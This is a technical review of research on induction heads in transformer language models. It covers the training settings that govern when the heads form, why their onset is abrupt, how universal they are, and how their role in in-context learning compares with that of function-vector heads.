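Aoyama and colleagues looked for the training settings that determine when induction heads form. They trained models based on GPT-2, with 50 to 350 million parameters, on a billion tokens each. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences in each update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. They also included six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a public family with snapshots from early in training. For each of the resulting 35 models, they took the onset to be the point where the best prefix-matching score begins its steep rise. A simple formula predicts the number of training tokens at that point:

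N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

The correlation between predicted and observed values is 0.986, and model size has no significant effect. For a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the three factors are about 574,000, 5.74 and 13.9, which gives a prediction of 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Three runs with these settings averaged about 53 million tokens.

According to the formula, doubling the batch size makes the heads form after about 23 percent fewer updates but 55 percent more tokens. The formula may also explain why models of such different sizes changed at similar times in the experiments by Olsson and colleagues. All of them had contexts of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per update, at least for the first 2 billion tokens.

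Those settings correspond to a batch of 128 sequences, for which the formula predicts an onset at about 0.37 billion tokens. The small models changed at 1 to 3 billion tokens, roughly three to eight times later. The most obvious reason is that Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula only to contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. They suspect that very long contexts can delay induction heads, because each head has to find the right token among more distractors.

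The learning rate could also explain some of the gap. Olsson and colleagues raised it gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so their models were still learning slowly at 0.37 billion. Aoyama and colleagues finished this warm-up after only about 10 million tokens in the models they trained. The two groups also defined the event differently: one marked the start of a rise in attention, and the other marked a window in which predictions improved. Their datasets and vocabularies differed too, and Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect the onset, citing a 2024 study by Aaditya Singh and colleagues. It isn't possible to tell from these runs which difference matters most, because so many things varied at once.

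### The role of repetition

Whether induction heads form depends on how repetitive the training text is. Aoyama and colleagues selected natural texts with different amounts of repetition while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. Having fewer repeated token pairs weakened the heads but didn't significantly change when they appeared. No induction heads formed when only 30 percent of the texts contained a repeated pair. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer either, since ordinary text that short rarely repeats a pair.

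They then generated artificial text to separate frequency, which is how often a token reappears in the same context, from reliability, which is how often the same token follows it again. Across 60 models, reliability mattered more. When tokens reappeared at 10 percent of positions, induction heads formed once reliability reached 30 percent. At 10 percent reliability they never formed, however often tokens reappeared. This makes sense because copying the token that came next last time does little to reduce the loss if that token is usually wrong.

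A short context therefore does not in itself prevent a model from learning induction. Tom Lieberum reported in a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues that models easily learn induction from synthetic data with contexts of only four tokens. He likewise said that the minimum length depends on the data, specifically on how useful induction is for predicting it.

### Why the change is abrupt

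Repetition makes induction useful for a model to learn, but it doesn't explain why induction heads appear so suddenly. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, suggest that the heads appear suddenly because each part of the circuit is of little use until the others are in place. They studied a simplified transformer with two attention layers, each with one head. The model receives N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items again, and must output that item's label.

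One paper proves that, for idealized data and weights that start at zero, training can change the model in only 19 independent ways, no matter how many parameters it has. In the paper's experiments, only three of these became important, and together they form an induction head. A model restricted to these three learned in almost the same way, but slightly faster. Gautam Reddy had earlier described induction heads with three equivalent parameters, and the newer paper explains how ordinary training produces them.

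The three parts develop in a fixed order, which runs backwards through the model:

1. The output layer learns to copy what the second head retrieves. An untrained head just averages everything in the context, but that average includes the correct label, so copying it helps a little. The benefit is proportional to 1/N.
2. The second head learns to match the repeated item. Even an untrained first head gives each label a faint trace of its own item, which is enough to start from. This signal is proportional to only 1/N², so this step is slow.
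3. The first head learns to attend to the item just before each label. With the other two parts in place, this brings a large benefit, so it happens quickly.

The loss therefore changes little for a long time and then drops sharply. In a further simplified version of the model, Muşat and colleagues prove that the total time grows with the square of N. When N is large, the head would take about a hundred times as long to form with ten times as many pairs.

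This only appears to contradict Aoyama and colleagues, who found that longer contexts led to induction heads after fewer updates. In ordinary training, a longer context also means more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, both of which help. The theory isolates the difficulty of finding the right token, which may dominate in very long contexts.

Memorization can also delay induction heads. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study models that can either memorize which token usually follows another or look it up in the context. Memorization is easier and comes first. Once it works, the examples it already handles no longer push the model towards induction, which reduces the training signal for induction to a fraction

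r + (1 − r)v

of what it was. Here r is the share of queries with tokens too rare to memorize, and v is how often a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. If both are 10 percent, the signal falls to 19 percent of its original strength. Repetition has the opposite effect: if the relevant pair appears three times in a long context instead of once, the signal is about three times as strong. This fits the importance of repeated pairs in the experiments by Aoyama and colleagues.

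Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, take the comparison with melting ice more literally. They analyse only the previous-token step and calculate which attention pattern best fits a given amount of training data. With softmax attention, there are two candidate patterns, one that spreads attention almost evenly and one that concentrates it on the previous token. At around 300 training sequences in their example, the concentrated pattern becomes the better fit, and the solution switches to it abruptly. This is a first-order transition, like the one between ice and water.

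Linear attention, a variant without the softmax, instead learns first to attend evenly to the whole context and then shifts gradually towards the previous token. Lavie and colleagues confirmed both patterns by training models with Adam. Their theory suggests that the softmax contributes to the abruptness, but the theory covers only half of the induction circuit and a task much simpler than predicting ordinary text.

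### How universal are induction heads?

Induction heads are a good test of universality, the claim in *Zoom In* that different networks learn the same features and circuits. The evidence that their behaviour recurs is strong. Olsson and colleagues found them in every model they examined with more than one layer. Aoyama and colleagues found them in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Lieberum found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. He gave the largest GPT-2 model the opening of *Harry Potter* with its first paragraph repeated. At almost every token in the repeated paragraph, one of the model's heads attended to the token that had followed the same word or word fragment in the original.

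The location of induction heads varies more. In the small attention-only models, they formed in the last layer. In five- and six-layer models with MLPs, more of them formed in the second-to-last layer. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the layers.

There is less evidence that the same circuit produces this behaviour in every model. Researchers have traced K-composition with a previous-token head in small attention-only models, but Olsson and colleagues could not fully reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. In GPT-2, they also saw signs of a different circuit they call pointer arithmetic, which relies on the information about each token's position that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream.

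In "the cat sat the", an earlier head at the final "the" attends to the first "the" and copies its position, 1, into the current token's residual stream. The induction head uses Q-composition to read this number and add one, so its query looks for position 2, which holds "cat". In the K-composition circuit, by contrast, "cat" already carries a record that "the" came before it. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained couldn't use this pointer arithmetic because their residual streams contained no position information.

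Both circuits can pass the behavioural test, so a high prefix-matching score doesn't show which one a model uses. Finding induction heads in many models is therefore good evidence that the models learn the same procedure, but much weaker evidence that they implement it the same way.

The same mechanism can form in different layers. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained such models in 2026 and found that the random starting weights determined which circuit formed. The outcome was hard to predict because the circuit that formed wasn't always the one with the largest starting weights. The two circuits that begin in layer 1 can share its previous-token head, so each partly helps the other form. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it needs the same layers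 for different purposes.

The evidence about timing covers fewer kinds of model. Studying when induction heads form requires snapshots from very early in training. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia, released in 2023, the only public model family that had them. The earliest snapshot of OLMo, another open family, comes after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed. Pythia uses softmax attention, as do GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. If Lavie and colleagues are right, models with linear attention should develop the previous-token step more gradually.

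## How much in-context learning induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might provide most in-context learning in large models. Finding an exact match and copying what followed seems too narrow a rule to explain much of what a model picks up from its prompt, but their hypothesis also covers looser matching. A literal induction head needs "A B … A" to predict B, while a fuzzy one could use an earlier pair that only resembles the present text, such as the same phrase in another language.

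They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect" and graded it separately for each kind of model:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads provide some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads provide most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

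The bottom right cell contains the hypothesis itself. The evidence for it is mostly that induction heads appear at the same time in training as the improvement in predicting tokens later in the context.

### Removing one head at a time

The causal grades rest mainly on ablation, which removes a head from a trained model and measures what changes. Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation, which sets one head's output to zero while freezing the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues had done. This method doesn't measure a head's influence on where later heads attend. For example, if the previous-token head in an induction circuit is removed, the induction head keeps working from its saved pattern. The copying is therefore attributed to the induction head alone, although the circuit needs both heads.

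From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in small attention-only models. Removing most other heads increased the difference. Those heads help with ordinary prediction, so removing them leaves more tokens that the model can predict only from the earlier text.

The effect of removing one head is a good measure of its importance in an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns, because such a model is almost linear. MLP layers make this measure less reliable. A neuron might use signals from two heads but work well enough with either, so removing one at a time would make both look unimportant. Removing a head can also disrupt a neuron by shifting its usual input, even if the head carried nothing useful. Olsson and colleagues therefore treated their results for models with MLP layers as only suggestive.

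"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its six full-scale models. A full set of ablations removes every head in turn, and the paper estimates that the compute required grows with model size to the power of 1.33. A model ten times as large would therefore need about 21 times as much compute to test.

### Heads that translate and match categories

For large models, Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads that do more than copy. They described three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model, all of which also attend and copy as induction heads should on repeated random tokens:

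| What the head does | Copying score (−1 to 1) | Prefix-matching score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies text literally | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translates | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches categories | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Olsson and colleagues gave the translation head a sentence in English, French and German. As the model processes the later versions, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word, even where the word order differs. The head doesn't always directly raise the logit of the right translation, and the researchers guess that later layers process its output.

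The test for the category-matching head used lines such as "April lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. There are four categories, so a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines would put about 25 percent there.

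One possible explanation is that earlier layers give similar vectors to words with similar meanings. A head that matches and copies these vectors could then translate or classify using the same mechanism. But Olsson and colleagues couldn't reverse engineer these heads, hand-picked them as examples, and didn't test whether the model translated worse without the translation head. The examples make the hypothesis plausible but provide little evidence of how much in-context learning works this way.

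### Function-vector heads

Some tasks are hard to explain by copying. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model can answer "Cairo" even though the word isn't in the prompt. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. found at about the same time that models form a compact vector that encodes the task the examples demonstrate. Adding this vector, called a function vector, to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples. The heads that produce the vector are called function-vector heads.

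Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2. They scored each head in three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
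3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much the correct answer gains.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But the scores are correlated. The strongest function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

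Because of this correlation, removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that encode the task, which could make an ablation study misleading. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a version in which they removed one kind of head but spared the top 2 percent of the other, or about 20 heads in a model with 1,024. They removed between 1 and 20 percent of all heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt.

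In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it badly, and the gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Earlier ablations of induction heads, including one by Bansal and colleagues at 66 billion parameters, had substantially reduced few-shot accuracy, but they hadn't controlled for the overlap.

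The token-loss difference, however, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with 345 million parameters or more, although this gap narrowed as models got larger. So part of the dispute is about whether "in-context learning" means predicting later tokens better or picking up a task from examples.

The few-shot accuracy result is strong evidence against the majority hypothesis in that narrower sense, but it doesn't completely separate the two mechanisms. A head at the 95th percentile for induction isn't in the protected top 2 percent, so the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed could still do some matching.

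### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads, which encode tasks, appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

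They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that models learn first and then replace with a more effective one. Alternatively, function-vector heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The training histories, which cover eight snapshots per model, can't show that the early induction was necessary. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which is hard to reconcile with the stepping-stone account.

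A better test is to discourage induction during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using a method they call Hapax. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they excluded a token from the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text. This removed 31.7 percent of tokens from the loss, and the model gained nothing from predicting those tokens by induction.

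The model trained with selected tokens excluded ended up 66 percent less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random tokens. In a check early in training, excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on this skill, so the drop wasn't simply due to having less to learn from.

The Hapax model still learned tasks such as naming capitals, at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5 percent accuracy, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's success came from copying a correct answer that appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples whose answer matched the correct one, the ordinary model fell to 15.1 percent and the Hapax model scored 22.1 percent. This comparison probably favours Hapax, because its training made it less likely to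 repeat an answer from the prompt, and every answer left in the prompt was wrong.

Function-vector heads also formed in the Hapax model and remained important for these tasks. This counts against the idea that models need a sudden burst of induction heads before they can learn tasks from examples. Induction heads may still play a smaller role, since the Hapax model had some, though they were fewer and weaker. A stricter version, relevant to fuzzy induction, also excluded pairs of merely similar tokens. It did worse than the ordinary model on most of the tasks where the two clearly differed, but better on 16 of 26 when the correct answer was missing from the examples.

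### Two ways to use the same context

Induction heads might come first simply because they are quicker to learn. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this in two-layer transformers with MLP layers. Each training sequence came from one of K Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities.

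A model can predict the next state from what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. An induction head does this by averaging over all the earlier matches, and it works even for a chain that was not in the training data. Alternatively, the model can infer which of the K training chains produced the sequence and predict from that chain's transition table. This needs less context, but the model must have memorized the table in its weights.

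Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for the recall strategy, which they call a task-recognition head:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

The first attention layer and MLP layer turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors into a task vector φ, and the second MLP layer, ψ, combines φ with the current state sₙ to predict the next one. To test this, the researchers took φ from a sequence from chain B and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from chain A. The model then predicted according to chain B's table.

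The circuit that forms depends on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, the model memorizes them and never develops an induction head. Between about 94 and roughly 7,000, the induction head forms first, but further training eventually replaces it with task recognition. With more than that, the model appears unable to memorize the chains and keeps the induction head. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because the replacement takes longer and longer as the number of chains approaches it.

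The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit the model learns first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. It rose about tenfold when they sped up memorization by labeling which chain the model's input came from. This offers a simple reason why induction could come first and then fade without being a necessary step, though a two-layer model of Markov chains is very different from Pythia.

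The study also reveals a problem with the best evidence from 2022, which came from small attention-only models. Induction heads most clearly provide most in-context learning in those models, but the competing task-recognition circuit couldn't have formed there because it needs MLP layers. It needs them because the vector λ has to be a nonlinear function of each pair. Averaging a linear function would lose the information about which state followed which.

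Task recognition can also extend beyond memorized chains. Gibson and colleagues found that a simplified version of the circuit could predict unseen chains almost as well as the best possible method, provided that K was large and φ had at least about 100 dimensions, enough to hold all the transition probabilities.

### Does more induction help?

Whereas Hapax reduced the reward for induction, Sabry and Belz (2025) increased it in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each size. In some runs, they inserted snippets into the training text, each consisting of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of a snippet before each natural text started at 50 percent and fell steadily to zero. They used the same amount of computation for every model of a given size, so the snippets replaced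 some of the natural text.

At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction behaviour appear in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had stronger early peaks, so the paper's summary that the snippets reliably increased induction activity is too broad. Scores on standard few-shot benchmarks hardly changed at any size. On a set of 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the natural-text model did clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

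Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the relative change in accuracy on those simpler tasks:

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
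| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text depended more on their induction heads, even where the snippets had made signs of induction appear earlier. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets created spare heads that could replace one another. We therefore can't infer from a head's high prefix-matching score how much the model relies on it.

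The table doesn't necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Sabry and Belz didn't exclude function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, so some of the drop in performance could come from losing heads that act as both. Several of the tasks also involve selecting something already in the prompt, which suits induction. The 17 percent gain from removing random heads in the smallest model suggests that the measurements are noisy.

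### The case for the original hypothesis

Defenders of the majority hypothesis can fairly say that its main measure was how much predictions improve later in the context, not few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues chose this measure because it doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks. They also counted fuzzy matching as induction, so some of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt protected as function-vector heads could be abstract induction heads that translate or match categories.

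Newer causal evidence comes from changing the training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training texts contributed most to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. They then retrained the models without these texts, or with extra copies of them, changing at most 10 percent of the data. Induction heads formed later without the texts and earlier with the extra copies, and in-context learning, measured by token loss, moved in the same direction. Changing the same number of random texts had no such effect.

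This experiment ties induction heads to in-context learning more directly than timing alone does. But repetitive text could also train other mechanisms that use repetition, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the heads. The models also ended with similar induction scores, so the choice of text mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

A bigger problem is that the token-loss difference mostly reflects copying. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only for tokens that induction couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement, and its score was no better than the Hapax model's. If the hypothesis depends on this measure, it nearly reduces to the claim that copying heads do most of the copying. That is still an important finding because so much text is repetitive, but it is much narrower than an explanation of how models learn tasks from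 a prompt.

### Newer ablations in larger models

Results from other recent ablations depend heavily on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on artificial token sequences whose structure they have to learn from the context. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing and severely impaired one with 3 billion, while removing random heads had little effect. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing up to ten induction heads made Llama 3.1 8B worse at recognizing patterns such as repetition, though the model could partly compensate when the repetition was in meaning.

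The most informative comparison is in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026). They trained an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and two variants on the same 100 billion tokens. One variant grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of its layers, and the other ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more damage to the token-loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt had found the same pattern.

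Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens, after removing 9 percent of heads. The harm from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing. This helps explain why the two measures disagree. For example, if removing function-vector heads adds 0.3 nats of loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, the token-loss difference doesn't change. If removing induction heads adds 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.1, even though the total damage is smaller.

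In the ordinary model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads, even for predicting late tokens. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important. Both variants also lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary model when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of their induction heads. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from two heads in the original four layers, so growing a model this way seems to multiply the induction heads that form early.
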